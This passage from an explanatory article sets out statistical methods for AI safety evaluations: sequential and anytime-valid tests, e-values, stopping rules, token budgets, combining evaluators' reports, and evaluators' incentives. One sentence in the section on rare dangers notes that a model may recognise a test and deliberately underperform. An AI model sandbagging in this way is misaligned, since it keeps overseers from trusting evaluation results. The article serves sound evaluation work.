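These thresholds are the likelihood ratios of a flag and a clean report. The evaluator in the earlier table of 1,000 models has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so its thresholds are 8 and 0.22. It keeps testing until the likelihood ratio of its evidence reaches one of these thresholds, so that the evidence is as strong as its report will imply.

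For example, suppose a safe model takes a forbidden action in 1% of trials and a dangerous model does so in 5%. Each such incident multiplies the ratio by 5, because it is five times as probable if the model is dangerous. Each trial without an incident multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The evaluator clears the model if the first 37 trials pass without an incident, and flags it if two incidents occur in the first 29. If one incident occurs in the first 37 trials, the evaluator can't clear the model before trial 77.

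A fixed-length test of about the same accuracy takes 85 trials. Wald's test takes about 52 on average if the model is safe and about 45 if it is dangerous. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average in these two cases.

Many models will fit neither description. If the true rate of forbidden actions is about 2.5%, the ratio does not tend to rise or fall, and the verdict depends largely on chance. The test also has no maximum length, so it may not finish before a launch date the developer has already chosen. If time runs out while the ratio is between the thresholds, the evaluator has reached no verdict, and the decision-maker should not treat its report as a pass.

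### Planned looks and unlimited looks

Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, have a maximum length. The evaluator decides in advance how many times it will look at the results, usually after batches of equal size. It sets a stricter standard for each look than it would for a single test, so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level.

Stuart Pocock's design applies the same stricter standard each time the evaluator checks the results. In the hacking comparison, replacing the 5% test with a 2% test would let the evaluator check after each of the 18 tasks with an overall false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Wins on the first six tasks would be enough for a flag.

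Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a standard that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. In the hacking comparison, a similar rule would flag the new model once it is nine wins ahead, with an overall false-alarm rate of 3.1%. The earliest possible flag would come after nine straight wins, but 13 wins in 17 tasks would also be enough, whereas the 2% rule requires 14. This suits an evaluator who expects to use most of its window and wants to stop early only if the evidence is overwhelming.

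Anytime-valid tests, which use e-values, do not require a schedule. An e-value is a nonnegative number that the evaluator calculates from the data. Its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. One can think of it as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the evaluator cannot expect to profit, so a large profit is evidence against it.

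The evaluator reinvests its winnings in each new trial by multiplying the e-values together. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) sets out Ville's inequality, which guarantees that if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, however many times the evaluator checks it. To limit the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the evaluator can stop and raise a flag as soon as the product passes 20.

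In the hacking comparison, the evaluator could multiply its stake by 1.5 for each win by the new model and by 0.5 for each loss. If the models are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, as the definition requires. Eight wins in a row take the stake to 25.6, which is enough for a flag. Ten wins in eleven tasks are also enough. This standard is much higher than the careless evaluator's five wins in a row, but this evaluator can stop on any day or continue for as long as it likes.

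Wald's running likelihood ratio is the simplest example of such a product. If the model is safe, the evaluator multiplies the ratio by 5 with probability 0.01 and by 0.96 with probability 0.99, so the multiplier again averages 1. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values from different points in time can be multiplied without losing validity. This also helps when several evaluators contribute evidence.

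An anytime-valid test lets an evaluator look at the results at any time, but according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a group-sequential design can be more powerful if the schedule of looks is known in advance. An evaluator with a guaranteed four weeks should probably schedule its looks and use a group-sequential design. If the developer may cut the window short, an anytime-valid test is safer.

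Evaluators often choose what to test next based on what they have already found, and this too can invalidate an ordinary test. Zhou and colleagues developed a method for such cases. It tests the hypothesis that the model performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs. The evaluator bets against whichever group it currently suspects, and can switch groups after any trial. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a firm conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

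Zhou and colleagues also prove that passing such a test is equivalent to having no weaknesses only if the evaluator's search is guaranteed to converge on a weakness if one exists, and then only as the testing budget grows without limit.

### Stopping when the score is precise

Many evaluators want to report a score, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes, rather than a verdict. They can stop testing once they know the score precisely enough. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool for this. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the tool.

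After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and the statistical model. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width δ. With δ at 0.05, the evaluator knows the score to within about 2.5 percentage points. The tool applies this rule to repeated attempts at a single task and to whole groups of tasks, so it can drop a task whose result is clear while continuing with the rest.

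Some scores are so variable that reaching this width would take an impractical number of trials. The tool therefore has a second rule, which Pilditch calls stabilisation. Under this rule, the tool fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops testing if the line is nearly flat, meaning that further trials are adding little precision.

Both rules risk stopping too early when successes are rare. A model that can carry out an attack once in 200 attempts will usually fail many times in a row, which soon produces a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with δ, so the interval must narrow to one percentage point instead of five. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

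Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score (pass or fail, a rating on a scale, and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. He ran all of the planned trials, about 2,000 per setting, and recorded where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The score at that point differed from the full score by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

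The results are encouraging for ordinary benchmarks but provide little evidence about rare dangers. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so the safeguard for rates below 1% was never triggered. Pilditch tested it in an appendix, using artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

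The early estimate in this test was too high, probably because the method starts by assuming that success rates are centred on 50%. Overestimating is the less harmful mistake for a safety decision. The test switched the safeguard on below 10%, whereas the released version does so below 1%. If the released tool compares the same estimate with its threshold, a figure of 2.7% would not trigger the safeguard. An evaluator looking for rare successes would benefit from raising the threshold.

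optstop also doesn't control false alarms as the tests above do. Pilditch relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the prior assumptions, and not on why the evaluator stopped. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* points out that Bayesian thresholds do not automatically limit the error rate under arbitrary stopping, and that designers have to check this by simulation. Both claims are correct, because they concern different guarantees. But in one of Pilditch's own simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so an evaluator should not take the stated probability literally.

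*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival method based on Pocock's design and tests it on 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping at a precision of 2.5 points either way, optstop's default, cut the number of examples by 80%, close to the average saving of 81% in Pilditch's tests. The percentages are not comparable, because a large saving may mainly show that the original plan was too big. The full benchmark has 14,400 examples, so the remaining 20% is still about 2,900, while optstop stopped after between 54 and about 860 trials.

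The method controls the error rate even when the evaluator checks the results repeatedly, and it offers several rules for when to stop. The most useful rule for a release decision is probably threshold crossing, which ends testing once the evaluator can be confident that the score is above or below a threshold set in advance. Among 1,000 pairs of models, the method distinguished 76%, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples.

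The method assumes independent trials, a set number of looks and a test statistic that roughly follows a normal distribution. The last assumption fails for rare events. If a model has never succeeded, the usual estimate of the variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though the model might still succeed in later trials.

*CELEUS* (2026) combines precision-based stopping with an anytime-valid guarantee. It selects informative questions and stops when its confidence interval, which remains valid however often it is checked, is narrow enough. In *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and warned that testing in stages can take longer even when it uses fewer trials. For an evaluator with four business days and plenty of computing power, running everything at once may be better.

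### Rare dangers

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and sees no incidents. If the true incident rate per trial is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any rate that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*.

| Trials without an incident | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
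|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

An incident rate of 0.1% means 1,000 incidents in a million uses, and evaluators rarely run enough trials to rule it out. In the hacking exercises that AISI used on Mythos Preview, recent models had five attempts at each task. A model that failed all five could still have a 45% success rate on that task. The average over all the tasks is far more precise, but an attacker may need to succeed at only one.

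Running 2,995 trials is feasible if each is a short question, but Pilditch notes that a single task in some benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing power. At $200 a trial, showing that one model's success rate is below 0.1% would cost about $600,000, or 6% of the American centre's annual allocation. optstop could not show this, because its model of pass-or-fail scores keeps every task's success rate at or above 0.25% for numerical reasons.

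An evaluator can also undermine the bound by changing its plan. Suppose an incident occurs during the 2,995 trials. A fixed-length test with one incident needs about 4,740 trials to rule out a rate of 0.1%, so the evaluator might extend the test to that number. That would give the model two chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the model passes at the first attempt 5% of the time and at the second another 2.6%, so the real error rate is 7.6%.

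An anytime-valid test avoids this. The evaluator bets against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 0.1%, at odds suited to a true rate of 0.02%. Each clean trial multiplies the stake by about 1.0008, and each incident multiplies it by 0.2. Without incidents, the stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 3,743 trials, a quarter more than the fixed-length test requires. But an incident adds only about 2,000 trials, and the evaluator does not have to start again.

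All these figures assume that the trials resemble the situations in which the model will be used. Asking the same question 3,000 times shows only how the model answers that question. A clean record also proves little if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

### A token budget is also a stopping rule

The evaluator also decides when to end each attempt, usually by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An attempt that reaches the cap counts as a failure even if the model was making progress. A low cap therefore ends the search for a capability early, much as running too few trials does.

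According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that a score measured while performance is still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

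In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where extra tokens stop helping. They let models submit answers repeatedly and replaced older parts of long attempts with summaries so that the models didn't run out of memory. On 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

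Some other fields showed similar gains. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. A far larger budget added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a cap that was adequate for last year's models may lead evaluators to underestimate this year's.

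Some evidence suggests that a modest token cap can be enough. In the tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the vast majority of successes took less than 2.5 million tokens. But the paper estimated the effect of smaller budgets by discarding successes that had used too many tokens, which cannot show what the failed attempts would have achieved with more. One model had hit its limit in about 81% of its failures on a hacking benchmark.

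Evaluators sometimes have good reasons for a low cap. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's explanation that removing the cap would push success rates too high to calculate "time horizons", which measure the length of task a model can complete. A fixed cap also makes it easier to compare models over time. But a score obtained under a low cap may be a poor guide to the damage a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

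A better stopping rule is to keep raising the budget until performance levels off. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat at a budget *B* when

(score at *B* − score at *B*/2) / log₁₀ 2 < 1 percentage point.

This means that doubling the budget adds less than 0.3 percentage points. With five attempts at each of the 71 hacking exercises (355 in total), a test meets the rule only if at most one attempt first succeeds in the second half of its budget. One more success can change whether the test meets the rule, so an evaluator using it would want more attempts or a wider margin. A flat curve may also reflect a poor harness. The weakest model in the 32-step attack levelled off too, apparently because it was stuck.

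A precise score therefore does not prove that a capability is absent. An evaluator could use optstop to establish that a model completes 2% of attacks within 2.5 million tokens, and the estimate could be accurate but irrelevant to an attacker who can use 100 million. Even a 2% success rate may be serious, because if each attempt costs $200, an attacker who can keep trying would expect to pay $10,000 for a success.

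With a limited budget, the evaluator has to choose between more attempts and longer ones. For example, 500 million tokens would allow 200 attempts of 2.5 million each or 10 attempts of 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, as in software engineering. If hacking is similar, the ten long attempts are more likely to show whether the model can complete a difficult attack at all, but they would give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. Pilditch suggests spending less effort on scores that are already precise and more on finding the limits of what a model can do. Running fewer trials on easy tasks, as optstop allows, could free tokens for some of the longer attempts.

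## When to stop calling in further evaluators

When an evaluator finishes its trials and submits a report, the decision-maker can act on it or pay for another one. Wald's approach to single trials also applies to reports. The decision-maker updates the probability of danger after each report and stops once that probability is low enough to release the model or high enough to hold it. But each step takes weeks rather than minutes, and the decision-maker has only a few evaluators to call.

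### An example with independent evaluators

Suppose the decision-maker sees a 20% chance that the model is dangerous before any outside testing. Every evaluator has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and errs independently of the others. The decision-maker releases the model if the probability of danger falls below 2%, holds it if the probability rises above 50%, and otherwise calls in another evaluator. The odds of danger start at 1 to 4. As before, a flag multiplies them by 8 and a clean report by 0.22.

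| Reports so far | Probability of danger | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Call an evaluator |
| 1 clean | 5.3% | Call a second |
| 2 clean | 1.2% | Release |
| 1 flag | 67% | Hold |
| 1 clean, 1 flag | 31% | Call a third |
| 1 clean, 2 flags | 78% | Hold |
| 2 clean, 1 flag | 9.0% | Call a fourth |
| 3 clean, 1 flag | 2.1% | Call a fifth |
| 4 clean, 1 flag | 0.5% | Release |

About nine in ten models need no more than two reports, and the average is 2.0 reports per model. Out of 1,000 such models, the decision-maker releases 8 of the 200 dangerous ones and holds 89 of the 800 safe ones.

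Many of those 89 are held because of when their false alarm occurs. The decision-maker holds a safe model immediately if its only false alarm comes from the first evaluator, but can still release it after three more clean reports if the false alarm comes from the second.

### Where the thresholds come from

With no more evaluators to call, the earlier threshold applies, and the decision-maker should release the model if the probability of danger *p* is below *H*/(*H* + *D*), where *D* and *H* are the losses from a wrong release and a wrong hold. The option of calling another evaluator replaces this single threshold with two. Let *c* be the full cost of one more report, including the delay. The decision-maker then compares three expected losses:

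- release now: *pD*
- hold now: (1 − *p*)*H*
- call another evaluator: *c*, plus the expected loss from choosing as well as possible after the report.

Cornfeld and colleagues set up their investor's problem in the same way. They prove that she can base her next step on her current belief alone. They know of no formula for the two thresholds, which have to be computed case by case. In their example with a fee of 1% of the gain, the investor stops consulting when her belief is below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

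If *H* is 1, *D* is 14 and *c* is 0.16, the optimal thresholds for the evaluators in the example are about 2% and 50%. If there were no more evaluators to call, the single threshold would be 1/15, or 6.7%. After one clean report, the probability of danger is 5.3%, so a decision-maker who couldn't call another evaluator should release the model, with an expected loss of 0.74. A second report would reduce the expected loss to 0.24, because the decision-maker would hold the model if it were flagged. The second report is therefore worth 0.50, about three times *c*. After two clean reports, the expected loss from releasing is 0.17, and a third report would reduce it by only 0.04, which is less than *c*.

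The first report is worth requesting mainly because a second can follow it. Holding the model without testing has an expected loss of 0.80. Requesting exactly one report gives the same total, an expected loss of 0.64 plus the report's cost of 0.16. The option to request further reports lowers the total to 0.53.

As reports become cheaper, the thresholds move apart, towards 0% and 100%. If a report costs more than about 0.65, none is worth calling for at any probability. Even a perfect report cannot save more than *pD*, so with these costs it is never worth testing a model whose probability of danger is below 1.1%.

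When to stop also depends on the decision-maker's own share of the losses. Suppose a developer would bear only 3 of the 14 units of harm from a dangerous release. After one clean report, its expected loss from releasing is 5.3% of 3, or just under 0.16. Another report would cost more than it could save the developer, so the developer releases the model. Of the models it releases, 5.3% are dangerous, compared with about 1.2% if it counted everyone's losses.

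Competition can also lead a developer to stop early. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two rivals who can pay for information before taking a risky action, where the first to act earns more. A decision-maker without a rival would use fixed thresholds. With a rival, gathering information also risks being overtaken, even if the information is free. In some equilibria, the rivals gather information for a while and then stop at a random moment, while in others they act without gathering any.

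The rivals Bai describes cannot see each other's actions, which makes them more eager to act first. AI developers can see each other's launches but usually not each other's plans for the next one, so the effect on them may be weaker. In the example's terms, a race raises *c*.

### Reports that cannot change the decision

Before calling an evaluator, the decision-maker can work out the probability of danger after each possible report. If every report would lead to the same decision, the evaluator is not worth calling for that decision.

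After the first evaluator raises a flag, the probability of danger is 67%. One clean report would reduce it to 31%, still far above the 6.7% threshold for release. Justifying release would take three clean reports in a row. Calling evaluators until one raises a flag or three have returned clean reports would cost 0.28 on average and reduce the expected loss from the decision by only 0.17, so the decision-maker should stop calling evaluators and hold the model.

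A weak evaluator's report may be unable to change the decision even when a good evaluator's report could. After two clean reports, a flag from another evaluator of the same quality would raise the probability of danger from 1.2% to 9.0%, enough to hold the model if no further reports were available. A flag from a hurried evaluator with a sensitivity of 40% would raise it only to 4.7%, and the decision-maker would release the model anyway.

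Such a report may still have other uses. If it identifies what is wrong with a model, the developer can fix the problem or choose suitable restrictions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that outside results can also help governments anticipate new risks. Developers may also need a record of their reasoning, since some regulatory frameworks require companies to explain in a model report why they went ahead with deployment (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

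A further report can also persuade people who were initially more worried. If a customer starts with a 50% probability of danger, two clean reports reduce that probability to 4.7%, and a third reduces it to 1.1%. The developer may therefore commission a third report for its customers even if it does not need one itself. That report does not have to delay the release, because customers can wait for it before they buy.

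### Any flag, majority or unanimity

A decision-maker may prefer a simple rule to calculating probabilities. Suppose five independent evaluators all report on a model, and each has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table uses the same losses and 20% prior probability of danger, and leaves out the evaluators' fees.

| Flags needed to hold the model | Share of safe models held | Share of dangerous models released | Expected loss |
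|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any flag blocks) | 23% | 0.03% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.04 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.1% | 5.8% | 0.16 |
| 5 (unanimity) | almost none | 67% | 1.88 |

Under the "any flag blocks" rule, all five evaluators clear a safe model with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the decision-maker holds 23% of safe models. Majority voting avoids nearly all of these errors but releases far more dangerous models. Requiring two flags to block a model works much better than either rule. Requiring all five flags is worse than holding every model without testing.

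Holding 23% of safe models is justified if a dangerous release is bad enough. With one flag and four clean reports, the probability of danger is about 0.8%. At that probability, the decision-maker should hold the model only if *D* is more than about 127 times *H*. This could be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic. It could also be true if a flag leads only to a short pause while someone checks the finding. If the pause does a tenth as much harm as a full hold, the ratio of *D* to *H* in the example rises from 14 to 140, and "any flag blocks" becomes the better rule for deciding when to pause.

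The calculation assumes that all five evaluators look for the same danger, so that each clean report counts as evidence against the flag. If only one of them tests for biological risk, the clean reports from the other four are not evidence against its flag. Clean reports are also irrelevant if the flag comes with proof, such as a complete attack that others can reproduce. One flag should be enough in both cases.

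Some of these rules also allow the decision-maker to stop early. Under majority voting among five evaluators, three matching reports settle the result. A safe model gets clean reports from all of the first three evaluators 86% of the time. Under "any flag blocks", the first flag ends the process, but the decision-maker can release a model only after all five evaluators have cleared it.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, identify another difficulty with rules that fail a model if it fails any one requirement. They look for market rules that make it unprofitable to offer a non-compliant model and profitable to offer a compliant one. Such market rules exist only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Each requirement may meet this condition on its own even though the full checklist does not.

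Suppose a developer needs at least 70% on each of two safety tests. One of its models scores 60% and 100%, and another scores 100% and 60%, so both fail. If the developer sends each user's request to one of the two models at random, the service averages 80% on each test and passes, although neither model has improved. Singh and colleagues point out that a regulator can prevent this by banning all such mixtures, but that the ban also excludes some compliant developers.

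### Combining the strength of the evidence

Counting flags gives a narrow failure the same weight as an overwhelming one. If evaluators instead report e-values, the betting payouts introduced earlier, the decision-maker can combine the strength of their evidence. In the shared example, a flag is an e-value of 8 against the hypothesis that the model is safe, and a clean report is an e-value of 0.22. If the model is safe, a flag has probability 0.1, so the average e-value is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.22, which rounds to 1, as the definition requires.

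How to combine e-values depends on how the evaluators' results are related. Vovk and Wang (2019) show in *E-values* that the decision-maker may multiply them if each is valid given the earlier results. Their example is laboratories that report in turn, each making sure its bet is fair given the earlier findings. If nobody knows how the results depend on each other, the decision-maker should average the e-values.

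Suppose one evaluator reports an e-value of 8 and another reports 4, and the decision-maker wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, which requires a combined value of 20. Multiplying gives 32, which is enough for a flag, but averaging gives only 6. In betting terms, multiplying means staking the winnings from the first bet on the second, while averaging means splitting the original dollar between the two. If the second evaluator had copied the first, the average would still be 8, but the product would be 64 even though the evidence would be no stronger than the original 8.

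Another formula that treats all evaluators alike can't avoid this loss if it must be valid under any dependence between their results. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever such a formula gives a value above 1, the average is at least as high.

An average is never higher than the largest value in it. After e-values of 8 and 4, a third evaluator would have to report 48 to bring the average up to 20. If that is implausible, calling another evaluator is probably pointless. If the e-values can be multiplied, their product is already 32, and any third value above 0.625 would keep it above 20. This is a reason to plan evaluations so that the decision-maker can multiply the results, for instance by giving each evaluator fresh questions and a separate method of marking the answers.

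*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) warns that the product of e-values has a large variance. If two evaluators report 8 and 4 and a third reports 0.1, the product falls from 32 to 3.2. For independent e-values, the decision-maker can instead multiply each pair and average the three products, which gives about 11. This method is less sensitive to one very low result, but it produces a smaller value than the full product when all three e-values are above 1.

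The threshold of 20 limits false alarms without using a prior probability or a measure of how harmful each error would be, which helps when a developer and a regulator disagree about both. But it can lead to a different decision. In the shared example, where the decision-maker started at 20% and held above 50%, a single flag with an e-value of 8 was enough to hold the model, but it falls short of 20. A low e-value against safety is not always evidence that a model is safe, because the evaluator may have made a poor bet. To clear a model this way, an evaluator needs a separate bet against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

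### Reports about different dangers

A report that finds no problem with hacking does not resolve another evaluator's concern about biological weapons, so the decision-maker should not average the two results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists four categories of risk that outside audits should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A model can be dangerous in one of these categories even if it is safe in the other three.

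Judging each danger separately lets false alarms accumulate again. Five independent tests for different dangers, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, will together flag 23% of safe models. Vovk and Wang offer a correction that keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. It replaces each e-value with the lowest average of any group of e-values that includes it.

The correction makes real dangers harder to detect. Suppose the evidence on biological weapons has an e-value of 40 and the evidence on four other dangers has an e-value of 0.5 each. The corrected value for biological weapons is 8.4, below the 20 at which the decision-maker would raise a flag. The original value would have to be 98 for the corrected value to reach 20. For the most serious dangers, it is probably better to leave out the correction and accept more false alarms.

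Clean reports also reduce the overall risk more slowly when they cover different dangers. Suppose the 20% risk in the shared example comes from three independent dangers of about 7.2% each, and a different evaluator tests for each one. After three clean reports, the chance that the model is dangerous in at least one way is 5.0%, almost the same as after one clean report when a single danger accounts for the whole 20%. The decision-maker needs a second clean report on each danger, six in all, to get below 2%.

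Some dangers will have no evaluator. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. If dangers that nobody tests for account for two percentage points of the risk, clean reports on the other dangers cannot bring the total below 2%. The decision-maker would have to restrict the release to reduce the harm, or find someone who can test for the remaining dangers.

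### Deadlines

Testing often ends because the launch date has arrived, regardless of how likely the model is to be dangerous. A deadline can also weaken the reports that evaluators finish. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack the time to develop new tests, build a harness suited to the model or repeat tests that failed to run properly. With more time, evaluators can also recheck apparent dangers, which reduces false alarms.

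Calling in more evaluators is a poor substitute for giving each one more time. If a short window cuts each evaluator's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, lowering the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to below 2% takes seven clean reports instead of two. After seven reports, 52% of safe models would have had at least one false alarm, compared with 19% after two.

If the launch date arrives after one clean report, the probability in the shared example is 5.3%, which is in the range where the decision-maker wants another opinion. If waiting is impossible, the single threshold of 6.7% applies and the model should be released. But a developer can usually postpone a launch. A second report is worth 0.50 at this point, so postponing is worthwhile if the combined loss from the report and the delay is less than half the loss from wrongly holding a safe model. Limiting access until the second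 report arrives may lead to a smaller loss than either a full release or a postponement.

Concern about delay seems to have shaped the length of the testing window in American policy. CBS News reports that President Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes the cut in the window to 30 days as the only significant difference between that order and the one Trump signed. Neither account mentions an estimate of how long adequate testing takes.

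The 30 days end when the first "trusted partners" get the model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), these include companies that operate critical infrastructure. If the public release comes later, evaluators could run further tests in between.

The reason a report is missing determines what a decision-maker can learn from its absence. The White House's request to test new models before AISI had nothing to do with what AISI would have found, so a report missing for that reason leaves the probability of danger unchanged, as Apollo's missing assessment did. In the shared example, a decision-maker who expected two clean reports and received one should put that probability at 5.3%, not 1.2%. But if a developer withholds a model because it expects a bad result, the missing report is a sign of danger. Outsiders often cannot tell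 which explanation is correct. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that involve confidential information.

Besides the delay, waiting longer carries the risk that the developer will change the model in the meantime, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. If a clean report lapses, the decision-maker has to remove it from the calculation. A model with two clean reports then goes from 1.2% back to 5.3%. The decision-maker needs another evaluator, or the same one again, before releasing it.

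## Why an evaluator might not do the work

The calculations so far give each evaluator a fixed sensitivity. In practice, sensitivity depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest performance or worst behaviour a model can produce. Outsiders can't easily see how much of this effort went into a report.

Some evaluators have a reason to work even without payments or penalties to encourage them. A government institute or a non-profit may want the right decision about a model for its own sake. But testing uses computing power and takes staff time that it could spend on another model. If others are testing the same model, the evaluator may be tempted to leave the hard work to them.

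### Effort pays only if the report matters

Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2012), in *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example in which 11 agents want to know which value the majority of them hold. Each agent's value is private and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent can pay 0.4 to look it up. The correct answer is worth 1 to each agent, so if they all look up their values, each gets 0.6. If one agent guesses its value while the other ten look theirs up, the guess affects the answer only when the others split five to five, which happens about a quarter of the time, and even then the guess is right half the time. Guessing is therefore worth about 0.88, so an agent who expects the others to look up their values will not look up its own.

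Calling agents one at a time can help. In a second example, four agents want to know whether they all hold the same value. Three lose nothing by looking theirs up, but the fourth loses 0.4. If the fourth goes first, it guesses, because its value matters only if the other three agree. If it goes last and the first three have reported the same value, the answer depends on its value. A guess is then worth 0.5 and looking is worth 0.6, so it looks. If the first three disagree, nobody needs to ask it.

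When everyone can see the replies, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz recommend always calling the most expensive agent that is still willing to work. This saves the cheap agents for moments when a report is less likely to matter. The cost-to-probability rule tends to put cheap evaluators first, but it assumes that every evaluator works when called. A decision-maker who doubts this may have to accept a more expensive order.

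### Hiding each evaluator's place in the queue

Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, looked for the best arrangement for a group whose members all want the same decision. Each member can privately work to get an imperfect signal about which decision is right, and nobody is paid for working. In the best arrangement, the decision-maker picks one member at random, asks for a report, and then either decides or picks another. Members learn neither their place in the sequence nor what others have reported. Working when called and reporting truthfully is then an equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by doing otherwise if the others work and report truthfully.

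Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of three evaluators loses 1 if the decision is wrong. An evaluator that does the work reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, and one that doesn't can only guess. The decision-maker calls the evaluators one at a time and stops when two agree.

If all three evaluators are willing to work, the decision is right 89.6% of the time. If the first or second guesses instead, this falls to 80%, so that evaluator gains 0.096 by working. The gain is small because its report changes the decision only when the other two would disagree, which happens 32% of the time. The decision-maker calls the third evaluator only after the first two disagree, so the third report determines the decision, and working raises the chance of a right decision from 50% to 80%.

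| What the evaluator knows when called | Gain from working | Worth an effort cost of 0.11? |
|---|---|---|
| It is first | 0.096 | No |
| It is second | 0.096 | No |
| It is third, after a disagreement | 0.30 | Yes |
| Nothing about its place | 0.124 | Yes |

The last row is a weighted average of the three gains. For every 100 models, the decision-maker makes 100 first calls, 100 second calls and 32 third calls. An evaluator that knows nothing about its place in the order should weight the gains in these proportions, which gives (100 × 0.096 + 100 × 0.096 + 32 × 0.30)/232, or 0.124.

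At an effort cost of 0.11, all three evaluators therefore work under secrecy but not under disclosure. If evaluators know their position in the order and can see earlier reports, the first might test the model and the second might just agree with the first's report. Or the first two might give opposite guesses and leave the work to the third. Either way, only one evaluator tests the model, and the decision is right 80% of the time.

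The additional testing under secrecy costs 0.145 per model and makes a wrong decision 9.6 percentage points less likely. One evaluator paying for all of it would save only 0.096 in expected losses, so it would not be worthwhile. But a wrong decision harms all three evaluators, so together they save 0.288 before the cost of testing, and the public benefits too.

The order must be random because evaluators in a fixed order would know their position. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz found that when all agents have the same costs, no fixed order does better than asking everyone at once, while a random order with hidden replies sometimes does. In the example, asking all three at once would give each a gain of only 0.096. Calling them in a hidden order lets the third skip the work when it isn't needed, so the work an evaluator does is more likely to matter.

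Gershkov and Szentes also describe the best stopping rule among those that always choose the better decision given the reports. The decision-maker stops once the evidence is precise enough, and the required precision falls with each report. In the example, the decision-maker is 80% sure after one report and asks for another, but stops at the same 80% after three reports that split two to one. The thresholds of 2% and 50% in the earlier example stayed fixed because those evaluators always worked.

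If testing is cheap enough, the best arrangement sometimes requires a decision that the reports do not support. Such a rule can raise the stakes for each evaluator, but it is hard to imagine a decision-maker following it, because they would have to release a model they believed was dangerous or hold back one they believed was safe.

### Where the assumptions fail

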